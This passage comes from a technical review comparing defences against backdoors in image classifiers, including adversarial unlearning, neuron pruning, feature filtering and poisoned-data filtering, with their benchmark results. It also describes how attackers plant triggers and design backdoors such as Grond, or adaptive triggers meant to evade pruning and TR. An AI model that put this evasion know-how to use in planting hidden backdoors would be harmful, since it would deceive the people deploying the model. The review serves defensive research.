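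The settings also differed. Zeng and colleagues generally used a learning rate of 0.1 for I-BAU, while BackdoorBench used the Adam optimiser with a rate of 0.0001. With Adam, the learning rate roughly determines how far each weight moves in one step, so a single round at the lower rate changes the model far less. A low rate doesn't always make I-BAU fail, since Zeng and colleagues used the same rate in their successful WaNet test. The smaller supply of clean images probably mattered less, since I-BAU had worked with 2,500 images and even with 100.

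Most of I-BAU's failures occurred on Tiny ImageNet, which the original paper did not include. Its clean set has about 25 images per class, compared with 250 for CIFAR-10, and its images have four times as many pixels. An untargeted search also has 199 wrong classes to choose from. It may find a shared perturbation that pushes images over ordinary class boundaries rather than the backdoor. This could explain why the ASR for BadNets remained at 98.31% on Tiny ImageNet, although I-BAU had removed the BadNets backdoor from a CIFAR-10 model.

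Too little computing time probably doesn't explain I-BAU's poor results on Tiny ImageNet. It ran for an average of 621 seconds, including the runs that never succeeded, compared with 263 seconds for SAU. The benchmark's recommended settings may have been unsuitable for this dataset. SAU worked much better than I-BAU with those settings, but the comparison doesn't show how well a carefully tuned I-BAU would have done.

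### Does the perturbation set have to contain the trigger?

SAU's guarantee assumes that the trigger lies within the perturbation set, and Wei and colleagues initially attributed the WaNet failure to a violation of this assumption. The trigger's average ℓ∞ norm, meaning the largest change it makes to any colour value, was 0.348 on Tiny ImageNet, but SAU searched only up to 0.2. On CIFAR-10, where SAU removed the same kind of backdoor, the norm was 0.172.

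Their other experiments show that this explanation is incomplete. SSBA's trigger had an even larger norm on Tiny ImageNet, 0.43, but SAU reduced its ASR to 0.11%. On CIFAR-10, they varied the brightness of a BadNets patch, which gave trigger norms from 0.31 to 0.67. These were all outside the budget, but ASR after the repair was never above 1.6%. When they reduced SAU's budget to 0.1, which is too small to contain the CIFAR-10 WaNet trigger, ASR for WaNet was still only 3.12%.

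The failure also depended on the network. When VGG19 replaced PreAct-ResNet18, SAU lowered ASR for WaNet on Tiny ImageNet to 2.52% with the same budget and kind of trigger.

Satisfying the assumption does not guarantee the best result either. The Blended attack in these tests used α = 0.2, so its trigger could not change any value by more than 0.2 and was always within the budget. Yet it had the highest ASR of the seven attacks after SAU's repair on CIFAR-10. The bound implies that the trigger will stop working if the repair eliminates every shared adversarial example, but five steps of PGD on a small clean set cannot find them all.

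Wei and colleagues suggest that SAU can remove a trigger outside the budget if some smaller perturbation has a similar effect inside the network. In a model with a BadNets backdoor, the features of a shared adversarial example were 38.75 away from those of the triggered image, compared with 80.55 for an adversarial example that the models did not share. This supports the idea, but it is a single illustration, and part of the difference may come only from the predicted class, as with the feature distances that Mu and colleagues measured.

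To test whether the kind of perturbation mattered, they replaced the pixel changes in SAU's search with small warps. On the PreAct-ResNet18 models for Tiny ImageNet, this reduced ASR for WaNet from 85.75% to 0.7%. But the warps failed against triggers that the pixel changes had removed, leaving ASR at 99.81% for BadNets and 79.72% for SSBA. Gao and colleagues had also found that the kind of perturbation mattered when they trained networks from scratch, but in their tests it was warps that stopped patch triggers.

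A combined version of SAU picks one of four perturbation sets at random for each batch. Three of them limit pixel changes in different ways, and the fourth contains warps. On Tiny ImageNet, this version reduced ASR to 0.49% for BadNets, 0.05% for SSBA and 0.15% for WaNet. Clean accuracy was 2.1 to 3.5 points lower than with the original SAU.

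## Can the perturbation be applied to neurons and internal features instead of images?

SAU needed small warps against some triggers and pixel changes against others. A defender who does not know the trigger can try to avoid this choice by perturbing the network instead of the image. Any trigger has to change the activity of some neurons to change the network's answer, so the defender might find the backdoor by searching over neurons, without having to guess whether the trigger is a patch, stripes or a warp.

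### Perturbing neurons

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, introduced this kind of search for backdoor repair. A neuron multiplies its inputs h by weights w, adds a bias b and passes the sum through a function σ, which typically outputs zero for negative sums. Adversarial neuron perturbation scales the weights and the bias by separate factors:

$$\sigma\big((1+\delta)\,w^{\top}h+(1+\xi)\,b\big)$$

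Every neuron has its own δ and ξ, each with a size limit of ε. PGD adjusts them to raise the loss on clean images, just as it adjusts pixels to make an adversarial example. In an image network, a "neuron" here means a whole channel, so all the weights of one filter grow or shrink together.

Wu and Wang ran the search on three ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10: one benign, one with a BadNets backdoor and one with an input-aware backdoor. At the same perturbation budget, the backdoored networks always made more errors than the benign one. In most of these errors, they predicted the target label, although none of the images contained a trigger.

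Class imbalance might have explained this, because the BadNets poisoning gave the target class 7,250 training images and every other class 4,750. Wu and Wang tested this by training a benign network on a set with the same imbalance, and its error rate stayed close to that of the first benign network. A SIG backdoor, which leaves the classes balanced, also made the network sensitive.

Their explanation is that backdoor neurons are dormant, with outputs close to zero until the trigger appears. Suppose a clean image gives such a neuron a weighted input of 1.0, and its bias is −1.1. The sum is −0.1, so the neuron outputs zero. With a budget of 0.4, the search can raise the weighted input to 1.4 and shrink the bias to −0.66. The neuron then outputs 0.74 and pushes the answer towards the target label, as it would if a trigger had raised its weighted input to 1.84. If the bias were −3, the same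 budget would leave the sum at −0.4, and the neuron would still output zero. The search can therefore activate only neurons that are fairly close to responding, unless changes in earlier layers also increase their input.

### Adversarial Neuron Pruning

Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) uses this sensitivity to decide which neurons to remove. It gives each neuron a mask m between 0 and 1, which multiplies the neuron's weights, and solves

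$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\Big[\alpha\,L(m\odot w,\,b)+(1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\xi\in[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n}L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\,(1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big]$$

where n is the number of neurons and both losses use clean images. The first loss measures the masked network's ordinary errors, and the second measures its errors under the worst perturbation. Wu and Wang set α to 0.2, which puts most of the weight on the second.

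Masking a dormant neuron raises the loss on clean images only slightly and removes one way the perturbation can raise the loss. In the example above, a mask of 0 would limit the weighted input to 0.4, too little to overcome even the reduced bias. Masking a neuron that helps to recognise cats would raise the clean loss more, so its mask tends to stay high.

The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Set every mask to 1.
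2. Draw random values of δ and ξ within the budget.
3. Move them one gradient step in the direction that raises the loss on a batch of clean images, and clip them to the budget.
4. Adjust the masks to reduce the whole objective, and clip them to the range from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, by default 2,000 times.
6. Remove every neuron whose mask is below a threshold of 0.2, and restore the others to full strength.

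ANP keeps the biases of the removed neurons to avoid further harm to clean accuracy, and it does no fine-tuning. A ResNet-18 has 4,810 neurons and about 11 million weights, so ANP learns far fewer parameters than a method that retrains the network. A small clean set may therefore be enough.

Batch normalisation brings a neuron's output to a standard mean and spread, then applies a learned scale and shift. If the perturbation multiplied both the weights and the bias by 1.4, the normalisation would cancel the change, so in networks that use it, ANP perturbs and masks the scale and shift instead.

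Wu and Wang tested Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) on six CIFAR-10 backdoors, using 500 clean images. On average, ANP reduced the attack success rate (ASR) by 96.44 percentage points and clean accuracy by 1.47. ASR ended below 1% for every attack except the label-consistent one, where it was 3.98%. Fine-tuning at a high learning rate reduced ASR by almost as much, 94.55 points, but reduced clean accuracy by 7.04. With 5,000 clean images, ANP reduced clean accuracy by less than one point. With 50, it still brought ASR down to 5.7% or less, but clean accuracy fell by four to eight points.

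The perturbation was needed to find the right neurons. When Wu and Wang left it out by setting α to 1, none of the masks came close to zero. Pruning the neurons with the lowest masks could still disable the backdoor, but it also removed useful neurons and reduced ACC much more than pruning with the perturbation did.

A more thorough search could make the repair worse. Against Blended with a budget of 0.4, a single gradient step per round gave an ASR of 0.46%, while ten steps gave 31.34%. Wu and Wang think that a strong perturbation makes too many neurons look suspicious. With a budget of 0.1, ten steps worked well, but one step left ASR at 65.19%. These results suggest that the budget and the number of steps have to be chosen together, although Wu and Wang describe ANP as insensitive to its settings.

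### Weaker results in later tests

Two groups later compared ANP with their own defences on CIFAR-10. *Neural Polarizer* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) used a PreAct-ResNet18 network, a 10% poisoning ratio and 2,500 clean images. *BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used a ResNet-18 and ANP's default settings. The table shows ASR after ANP.

| Attack | Wu and Wang | Zhu and colleagues | Xu, Liu and colleagues |
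|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.45% | 3.83% | 2.13% |
| Blended | 0.46% | 47.14% | 97.24% |
| Input-aware | 0.88% | 1.57% | 0.44% |
| WaNet | Not tested | 1.54% | 13.84% |
| SSBA | Not tested | 16.18% | Not tested |
| Low-frequency | Not tested | 26.38% | Not tested |
| Trojan | Not tested | 84.82% | Not tested |

The disagreement over Blended is hard to explain. Wu and Wang's test and the one in *BAN* both used a ResNet-18, a poisoning ratio of 5% and a random-noise pattern that made up 20% of the triggered image, yet ANP nearly eliminated the backdoor in one test and hardly affected it in the other. Wu and Wang's experiment with the number of steps shows that small changes to the search can have a large effect on this attack, so ANP may be less dependable than its original averages imply.

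Zhu and colleagues based their settings on BackdoorBench, so their figures for ANP may be better than a defender could achieve. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) point out in *TARE*, an audit of BackdoorBench, that the benchmark picks ANP's pruning threshold by looking at ASR on the test set. A real defender has no triggered images and cannot do this. Xu, Xu and Zhu also ran ANP on control networks whose training data contained at most ten poisoned images, too few to create a working backdoor. ANP lowered these networks' ACC by 2.49 points with the benchmark's threshold and by 6.44 points with a rule that ignores ASR.

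### Repair with one image per class

Chai and Chen (2022), in *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking*, found that ANP's search breaks down when clean images are very scarce. They perturbed the neurons of a BadNets model using different amounts of data. With only 10 images, the perturbed network's predictions were spread fairly evenly over the classes instead of concentrating on the target label, so the perturbation gave little indication of where the backdoor was. ANP also considerably reduced the accuracy of a small VGG network, because removing one neuron at a batch normalisation layer cuts off a whole channel and a small network has few channels.

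Their alternative, Adversarial Weight Masking (AWM), gives every individual weight θ its own mask. The masks remain fractions, so AWM can weaken a connection without deleting a neuron, and it needs no pruning threshold. AWM also replaces the neuron perturbation with a single image perturbation Δ, shared by all the clean images as in I-BAU:

$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^d}\Big[\alpha L(m\odot\theta,x,y)+\beta\max_{\|\Delta\|_1\le\tau}L(m\odot\theta,x+\Delta,y)+\gamma\|m\|_1\Big]$$

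Here d is the number of weights, and τ limits the sum of the absolute changes in Δ. The last term penalises large masks, which encourages AWM to suppress more weights. AWM therefore goes back to searching for a perturbation of the image, and changes the network only to repair it.

With one clean image per class, ten in all, AWM reduced ASR for five attacks on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 from at least 97.9% to between 8.7% and 10.7%. Chai and Chen regard about 10% as complete removal, because a clean model would put roughly a tenth of the test images in the target class. ANP left ASR between 13.9% and 76.2%, and I-BAU never brought it below 89%. AWM also lowered ACC from about 88% to between 70% and 78%.

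Chai and Chen also added the parts of AWM to ANP one at a time. In the ten-image test against BadNets, the fractional masks cut ASR from 34.4% to 10.2%. Switching from neuron to image perturbations then left ASR almost unchanged but raised ACC from 73.3% to 80.4%. Accuracy also improved for the other four attacks. With so little data, perturbing images seems to identify the harmful weights more precisely than perturbing neurons.

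### A filter inside the network

In Neural Polarizer, Zhu and colleagues insert one new layer into the backdoored network and train only that layer. They compare it to an optical filter that passes light with one polarisation and blocks the rest. The layer is a 1×1 convolution followed by batch normalisation. At each position in the image, it replaces each channel's value with a weighted mixture of the channels' values.

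A simplified case shows how mixing channels can remove a trigger. Suppose the trigger always adds some multiple of the same pattern u, a vector of length 1, to the channel values z. A linear layer can delete it by computing

$$z' = z-(u^{\top}z)\,u$$

The layer also deletes any component of the useful features along u and leaves the rest unchanged.

The defender does not know u, so the layer has to learn what to filter. It starts by passing everything through unchanged. For each clean image x with label y, the method takes the most probable wrong class y′ as a guess at the target label. PGD then finds an image perturbation δ that pushes the network towards y′. Training adjusts the layer to minimise the sum of three losses:

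$$\begin{aligned}
L_{\text{clean}}&=-\log p(y\mid x)\\
L_{\text{target}}&=-\log\big(1-p(y'\mid x+\delta)\big)\\
L_{\text{restore}}&=-\log p(y\mid x+\delta)-\log\big(1-\max_{k\ne y}p(k\mid x+\delta)\big)
\end{aligned}$$

L_clean has a weight of 1 and preserves accuracy on ordinary images. L_target and L_restore each have a weight of 0.4. L_target penalizes predictions of the guessed label, as SAU does, and L_restore goes further than SAU by training the model to predict the correct label for the perturbed image.

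Across eight attacks on CIFAR-10, the added layer reduced average ASR from 94.9% to 1.6%, while average ACC fell from 92.9% to 90.8%. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the test on three attacks with only 50 clean images, ASR was at most 10.8% and ACC was between 86% and 90%.

Aiming the perturbation at a guessed label worked better than untargeted PGD, which left the low-frequency attack with an ASR of 17.2% rather than 0.2%. BadNets did not require adversarial training, since training the new layer with L_clean alone reduced its ASR to 1.2%, but Blended stayed at 99.6%. Placing the layer early in the network reduced ACC. Zhu and colleagues suggest that features are easier to separate in deeper layers.

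The original layer applies the same filter to every input. *Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer* (2025) also gives the layer the backdoored model's prediction, so the filtering can depend on the class that a trigger may have produced.

### Neuron noise for detection and repair

BAN uses neuron perturbations to decide whether a model has a backdoor, and then to remove it. The perturbation search closely follows Wu and Wang's, but its results varied widely from one random start to another. Xu, Liu and colleagues therefore added a mask m over the features g(x) that enter the final layer F:

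$$\min_m\; L\big(F(g(x)\odot m),y\big)-L\big(F(g(x)\odot(1-m)),y\big)+\lambda\|m\|_1$$

The features that m keeps should be enough for a correct answer, and the features it leaves out should give a wrong one. The penalty stops m from keeping everything. BAN then perturbs the neurons and classifies clean images using only the features that m left out. If the wrong answers concentrate on one class, BAN flags the model as backdoored, with that class as the target label.

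The main detection test covered 300 backdoored and 60 benign CIFAR-10 models with three network designs. BAN's average detection accuracy was 97.22%, compared with 86.39% for the best rival and 60.56% for Neural Cleanse, and it raised no false alarms on the benign models. The penalty weight, λ, needs careful tuning. In one example, raising it from 0.7 to 0.8 shrank the mask from 96% of its maximum size to 7%. Xu, Liu and colleagues used 0.75 and noted that a defender can choose the value by watching the mask's size, without knowing whether a backdoor is present.

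To repair a model, BAN fine-tunes it on clean images with and without the neuron perturbation:

$$\min_{w,b}\;L(w,b)+0.5\,L\big((1+\delta)\odot w,(1+\xi)\odot b\big)$$

BAN is adversarial training with the perturbation applied to neurons instead of images. It changes the weights so that the network still classifies images correctly when the perturbation activates suspicious neurons, whereas ANP deletes those neurons. With clean data equal to 5% of the training set, BAN reduced the average ASR of five attacks on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 from 99.32% to 2.21%, while ACC fell from 93.80% to 92.43%. The same fine-tuning without the perturbation left average ASR at 38.76%, almost entirely because it failed against BadNets and Blended. BAN was less effective on a Swin transformer, where Blended still had an ASR of 26.20% and ACC fell by about six points.

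### Can the backdoor neurons be separated from useful ones?

ANP and BAN do not require the defender to guess what the trigger looks like. With the same settings, BAN reduced ASR to 1.97% for the BadNets patch and 0.91% for the WaNet warp. AWM and Neural Polarizer have less of this advantage because they still use image perturbations to imitate the trigger, but both worked against WaNet on CIFAR-10.

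All four methods assume that the network processes the trigger at least partly separately from the features it needs for ordinary images. ANP depends on this most directly because it removes whole neurons. Wu and Wang found a nearly ideal case in a small network trained on handwritten digits, where removing two neurons reduced ASR from 99.99% to 0.43% and ACC only from 99.34% to 99.04%.

*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) reports that common image attacks tend to leave prominent backdoor neurons that a defender can separate from benign ones. It also presents Grond, an attack designed to avoid leaving such neurons. A pruning defence that found a few backdoor neurons in models with ordinary attacks could not find them in a Grond model. An attacker who expects this kind of repair can therefore try to avoid leaving neurons that a defender can separate.

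The functions can also overlap without such a design. *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models* (2024) applied ANP to a backdoored diffusion model. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step, and they can also clean a classifier's inputs. In one setting, clean accuracy was below 25% by the time ASR had fallen below 20%. The paper attributes the loss of accuracy to the backdoor being closely entangled with the model's normal noise removal.

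## Can it work when the training data are still poisoned?

I-BAU, SAU and the neuron-based repairs all rely on a small set of images whose labels the defender can trust. A defender who collected photographs from the web may have only the training data that the attacker altered. Adversarially perturbing a poisoned image weakens the trigger but leaves the false label in place, so training on the perturbed image can strengthen the backdoor.

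This problem limited adversarial fine-tuning on heavily poisoned data. Composite adversarial training works without finding the poisoned images, but it considerably reduces accuracy on clean images. Niu and colleagues also mention a 2021 proposal by Geiping and colleagues to train a network against poisons generated during training. Several later methods instead use an adversarial attack to find the poisoned images.

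### Why triggered images resist the attack

The earlier two-feature model, with weights w = (1, 4), shows how an attack can reveal a poisoned image. The clean image (−1, 0) has a score of −1, and its triggered copy (−1, 1) has a score of 3, which agrees with the false label. The smallest change that reverses the model's answer has length

$$\frac{|w\cdot x|}{|w|}$$

The smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction has size 1/√17, or about 0.24, for the clean image and 3/√17, or about 0.73, for the triggered one. An attack with a budget of 0.5 would therefore change the prediction for the clean image but not for the triggered one.

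A faint trigger can remove the difference. If the trigger is half as strong, the image is (−1, 0.5) and its score is 1, so a change of 0.24 is again enough to flip it.

The model also suggests that a successful attack on a triggered image may well produce the true label. Pushing (−1, 1) to the boundary moves it to about (−1.18, 0.29), which removes most of the trigger. Just past that point, the image's real content outweighs what is left of the trigger.

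*How to Train a Backdoor-Robust Model on a Poisoned Dataset* (Pu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) offers a proof that triggered images keep the target label when perturbed. The proof treats the network as a kernel regression, which classifies an image by its similarity to the training images, and the result holds as the number of poisoned images approaches the number of clean ones. The paper's main experiments poisoned only 5% of the data, far from that limit, so measurements on real networks are better evidence than the theorem.

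### Filtering first, then training adversarially

The tests by Zhao and Wressnegger suggest a division of labour: a small attack can single out images with patches, and adversarial training can suppress faint triggers. Their defence, adversarially robust anti-backdoor learning (A-ABL), combines the two:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way for 20 passes through all the data, so that it learns the backdoor along with the task.
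2. Attack every training image with a budget of 2/255, and discard the images that keep their label.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the remaining images, using PGD with a budget of 8/255.

The second step uses five iterations of a gradient attack similar to PGD. On Tiny ImageNet, whose images are larger, the budget is 1/255. A-ABL decides which images resisted the attack by computing a loss on each attacked image, using a loss function that exaggerates the difference between right and wrong answers. The losses tend to form two clusters, and a standard thresholding method from image processing places the cut-off between them, so the defender does not have to guess the poisoning ratio.

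The third step needs a perturbation budget at least as large as the second's. A poisoned image passes the filter because a change of 2/255 was enough to override its trigger, and the final training searches over changes of up to 8/255.

This table shows which step stopped each backdoor on CIFAR-10. The second column gives the percentage of images left after filtering that were poisoned. Before filtering, it was 10%, except in the label-consistent attack, which poisoned half of the target class.

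| Attack | Poison left after filtering | ASR, ordinary training on the filtered data | ASR, adversarial training on all the data | ASR, A-ABL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.13% | 4.53% | 100% | 1.26% |
| Trojan | 0.06% | 1.56% | 100% | 1.44% |
| Label-consistent | 0% | 0.63% | 99.97% | 0.59% |
| Input-aware | 0.32% | 99.93% | 99.83% | 6.88% |
| Blended | 10.04% | 99.95% | 3.37% | 2.59% |
| SSBA | 10.49% | 100% | 7.57% | 4.94% |
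| WaNet | 11.52% | 98.60% | 3.61% | 3.31% |

Filtering alone stopped the first three attacks, and adversarial training alone stopped the last three. Stopping the input-aware attack took both. The filter missed about 130 of its poisoned images, which were enough for ordinary training to produce an almost perfect backdoor. Adversarial training failed on the full data but worked when so few poisoned images remained.

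A-ABL was similarly effective on the other datasets, with an average ASR of 1.3% on German traffic signs and 1.8% on Tiny ImageNet. At lower poisoning ratios of 1% and 5% on CIFAR-10, ASR never exceeded 6%. At 20%, WaNet had an ASR of 14.28%, and ACC fell to 72.17%. WaNet adds two randomly warped images for every poisoned one, so at that ratio the attacker had altered 60% of the training set.

The adversarial attack helps find patches that are missed by other methods. When BadNets poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, the ordinary training loss was clearly lower on poisoned images than on clean ones. At 1% this gap disappeared, but a gap remained when the losses were measured on adversarially attacked images. Random augmentation was a poor substitute for the attack. When Zhao and Wressnegger used a strong form of it to filter the BadNets training set, only 18% of the images remained, and 6.2% of those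 were still poisoned.

The filter also discards clean images. On unpoisoned traffic-sign data, it removed about half the images, although ACC was only about two points lower than after adversarial training on the full set. Adversarial training itself lowers accuracy much more. On CIFAR-10, A-ABL had an average ACC of 82.9%, compared with 93.6% for ordinary training on the same filtered images, but the final network classified 47% of adversarial examples correctly at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

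Zhao and Wressnegger don't report testing A-ABL against an attacker who knows about it. Such an attacker could poison the data with a faint trigger that passes the filter, then use a stronger version on the trained network. Chen and colleagues found that this works against undefended networks with blended images, but the adversarial training in A-ABL's third step might prevent it.

### Giving poisoned images their true labels back

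In *Adversarial-Inspired Backdoor Defense via Bridging Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Yin, Wang and colleagues measured each training image's resistance by counting the PGD steps needed to change the model's prediction. This is a finer measure than checking whether the prediction changes within a fixed budget. They planted six backdoors in ResNet-18 networks, each by poisoning 10% of CIFAR-10. For all six, triggered images usually took more steps than clean ones.

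Yin and colleagues also recorded the network's new answer each time an attack succeeded. For each backdoor, at least 40% of the triggered images whose label changed received their true label. They suggest that after a successful attack, the image no longer activates the neurons that respond to the trigger, so the network's answer depends more on the rest of the picture. This fits the two-feature example, in which the attack removed most of the trigger.

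Their defence, AIBD, uses both observations. It trains a network on all the data, attacks every image and ranks the images by the number of steps the attack needs. It also weights each count by the gradient of the loss, because triggered images tend to have smaller gradients. The defender treats the share q of images with the highest counts as poisoned, relabels each with the network's answer after the successful attack, and then trains on the whole set.

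The defender does not know the right value of q, so AIBD starts it at 20% and lowers it two percentage points at a time. If q is too large, many clean images get wrong labels and accuracy drops within the first few passes. If q is too small, accuracy looks normal but some poisoned images keep their false labels. AIBD therefore stops at the largest q for which accuracy is close to that of the backdoored network. This rule uses clean accuracy, so a defender would probably want some trustworthy test images, even though the training needs none.

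In tests on five of the CIFAR-10 attacks, AIBD isolated 98.35% of the poisoned images on average and wrongly isolated 1.35% of the clean ones. Across all six attacks, average ASR fell from 99.7% to 0.33%, while ACC fell from 86.8% to 85.0%. On traffic signs, average ASR was below 0.1% and ACC hardly changed. AIBD uses adversarial examples only to sort and relabel the data, which probably explains why it loses so little accuracy. The final training does not make the network resist adversarial examples.

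Finding the poisoned images seems to matter more than giving them the right labels. When Yin and colleagues assigned random labels to the isolated images instead, average ASR was only 1.26%, and ACC was 83.2%. Training the network to unlearn the isolated images worked less well, with an ASR of 2.77% and an ACC of 78.5%.

Relabelling a poisoned image from a clean-label attack makes its label wrong, because the image already has its true label. The new label would still weaken the link between the trigger and the target class, but it would also train the network to misclassify the image's real content.

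AIBD was less reliable at low and high poisoning rates. The attack success rate was higher when only 1% of the data were poisoned, because the weaker backdoor made poisoned images harder to tell from clean ones. At 20%, AIBD did not isolate all the poisoned images, accuracy on clean images dropped and the attack success rate rose slightly. The main experiments did not include an attacker who knew about the defence.

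### Do faint triggers resist or not?

Yin and colleagues found that images with Blended and WaNet triggers were harder to flip than clean ones, whereas Zhao and Wressnegger found that they flipped about as easily. Different measurements may explain part of this disagreement. Two images can both flip within a fixed budget even if one takes more steps, and AIBD's ranking would reflect the extra steps. But Yin and colleagues report that WaNet was among the attacks whose images took the most steps, so the measurements are unlikely to explain the whole disagreement.

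The strength of the trigger may matter too. Zhao and Wressnegger made their Blended images with an opacity of 0.1, while Pu and colleagues used 0.2 and found that most Blended images resisted perturbation. In the two-feature example, doubling the trigger from 0.5 to 1 likewise tripled the change needed to flip the image. Opacity cannot explain the disagreement over WaNet, which has no opacity setting.

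The training also differed in that Yin and colleagues added no data augmentation, so their networks may have fitted the triggers more closely. Until someone varies these conditions one at a time, a defender cannot assume that a filter of this kind will find faint triggers. The disagreement matters less for A-ABL than for AIBD, because A-ABL's final step suppresses the faint triggers that its filter misses, and AIBD has no such step.

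### Using the signal to find clean images

Pu and colleagues found that clean and poisoned images overlap too much in their resistance to adversarial changes for a single test to separate them. Their method, AdvrBD, therefore first picks out only the images that are most clearly clean. It applies an adversarial change to a random patch of each image and measures how much the network's class probabilities shift. The images with the largest shifts are probably clean.

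AdvrBD then makes the backdoor more prominent by training the network to unlearn the images selected as clean and keep learning from the rest. It then repeats the selection. The network gradually loses its ability to do the real task but still responds to the trigger. Finally, AdvrBD assumes that every training image this network misclassifies is clean, and trains a new network on those images alone. It can then use the new network to relabel the discarded images and add them back.

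The main tests used a ResNet-18, a poisoning ratio of 5% and five attacks: BadNets, Blended, SIG, WaNet and a patch attack designed to work in physical scenes.

| Dataset | ACC, no defence | ACC, AdvrBD | ASR, no defence | ASR, AdvrBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.1% | 85.1% | 88.4% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.6% | 59.0% | 88.4% | 0.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 38.8% | 37.9% | 98.8% | 0% |
| Imagenette | 94.1% | 70.2% | 84.3% | 0% |

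The large loss of accuracy on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, is probably due to the dataset's small size. It has only 9,469 training images, so a filter that discards clean images does more harm. The seven other defences in the test had even lower average accuracy.

The ASR figures are suspiciously low. A clean network with 85% accuracy on ten classes would misclassify between 1% and 2% of the other classes' images as the target class, yet AdvrBD's ASR was exactly 0% on four of the five CIFAR-10 attacks. This is possibly because the network with the enhanced backdoor also classifies genuine target-class images correctly. AdvrBD would then discard them as poisoned, and the final network would rarely predict that class. Accuracy on the target class alone would show whether this happened.

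Pu and colleagues also tested three attacks designed to evade detection. These add some triggered images with correct labels, so the trigger does not always lead to the target label and the poisoned images stand out less. AdvrBD kept ASR below 1% on all four datasets. However, other researchers designed these attacks against different defences, and two of the three were undemanding tests on CIFAR-10, where their ASR was below 54% before any defence.

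### Repairing the model and the data in turn

Niu and colleagues' method, Progressive Unified Defense (PUD), starts with a backdoored network and a random tenth of the poisoned training data. It extends the earlier version of adversarial fine-tuning that discards images on which the backdoored and repaired networks disagree.

PUD adds a statistical filter called SPECTRE, which looks for poisoned images by finding outliers, both before the repair and after each round. It also replaces the latest network in the comparison with an average of the networks from successive rounds, which makes the comparison more stable. Finally, it trains the network to unlearn the images that the filters discard, so the attacker's own examples help to remove the backdoor.

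The extra filtering was especially useful against BadNets. In a test with 5,000 poisoned images, the earlier version missed 59 and PUD missed 8. When the defender could use the whole training set, BadNets had an attack success rate of 11.3% with the earlier version and 1.1% with PUD.

With a tenth of the data, PUD left the attack success rate between 0.3% and 1.4% for five attacks on CIFAR-10, while accuracy on clean images was at least 92%. On traffic signs and ten classes of ImageNet, the attack success rate was at most 1.5%. PUD's repeated rounds also make the network more robust to adversarial examples. In one test with a Blended backdoor, accuracy on these examples rose from 0.24% to 59.35%. Niu and colleagues report no test against an attacker who knows about PUD.

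### Trapping the trigger in a branch that can be removed

*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that uses no adversarial examples. The method, Trapping and Removing (TR), adds a shallow branch alongside the main network that runs from the input straight to the final classifier. The defender trains both together on the poisoned data, then deletes the branch.

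TR relies on triggers being easier to learn than real objects. In the first few passes through the data, the shallow branch had a higher attack success rate than the main network and lower accuracy. But when Zhu, Wang and colleagues trained the two parts without any further measures, the main network later learned the backdoor too, and its attack success rate averaged 90.8% across five attacks.

TR therefore adds loss terms that push the two parts' features and predictions apart for every image. It also stores each part's average features for each class from the previous pass. It keeps the branch's features close to the branch's own averages and pushes each part's features away from the other's averages, so that the main network does not learn the trigger later. With all the terms in place, average ASR across the five attacks was 0.48%. When any one term was removed, at least one attack succeeded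 in planting a backdoor.

Disagreement on every image could also stop the main network from learning clean images that the branch happens to learn first. To prevent this, TR combines the two predictions with weights that depend on their uncertainty:

$$P = w_o P_o + w_h P_h,\qquad w_o=\frac{E(P_o)}{E(P_o)+E(P_h)},\qquad w_h = 1-w_o$$

Here P_o and P_h are the predictions of the main network and the branch, and E is the entropy, which is high when a prediction is uncertain. If the branch is already confident about a clean image, the main network gets most of the weight and has to learn that image too. By the end of training, the branch classifies only about 10% of clean images correctly, which is no better than guessing.

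This table compares the five methods' average results on CIFAR-10. None of them trains on data that the defender knows to be clean. For A-ABL, the first accuracy figure comes from ordinary training on the filtered data.

| Method | Use of adversarial examples | Attacks | ACC, ordinary or undefended | ACC, defended | ASR, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-ABL | Filtering and final training | 7 | 93.6% | 82.9% | 3.0% |
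| AIBD | Filtering and relabelling | 6 | 86.8% | 85.0% | 0.3% |
| AdvrBD | Filtering | 5 | 87.1% | 85.1% | 0.5% |
| PUD | Repair | 5 | 94.6% | 92.8% | 0.7% |
| TR | None | 10 | 89.8% | 89.4% | About 1% or less |

The networks and training procedures differed, so the drop in accuracy is more informative than the final accuracy. TR had the smallest drop. In one test, training took 1,332 seconds with TR, not much longer than the 1,052 for normal training. TR also worked on larger problems. When Zhu, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned vision transformers on ImageNet with 10% of the data poisoned, TR reduced ASR from at least 97% to below 1%, with an accuracy loss of at most 1.3 points. They compared TR with ten other defences, but not with the other four in the table.

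These results make A-ABL's loss of accuracy hard to justify for a defender who only wants to stop a backdoor. A-ABL and PUD make more sense for someone who also needs robustness to adversarial examples, which TR is not designed to provide.

TR's very low ASR, however, shows only that the network rarely gives triggered images the target label. The branch predicts the target label on these images, and training pushes the main network towards some other answer, which need not be the true label. Zhu, Wang and colleagues scored TR by ACC and ASR rather than R-ACC.

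TR was tested against two attackers who knew about it. One optimised a separate trigger for each image, within a budget of 8/255, to keep the network uncertain about poisoned images and so slow its learning of the backdoor. The other optimised the triggers so that the shallow branch would fail to learn them. This worked in the attacker's own copy of the network, where the attack success rate (ASR) was 99.84% for the main part and only 55.59% for the branch. When the defender trained a new network with TR on the poisoned data, ASR was 0% for the first attack and 0.01% for the second.

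Zhu, Wang and colleagues attribute these failures to triggers that work poorly on a network with different starting weights. If so, the attacks might have failed even without TR. Training an undefended network from new starting weights on the same poisoned images would show how much of the protection came from the defence.

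## How much clean accuracy does the defence cost, and why?

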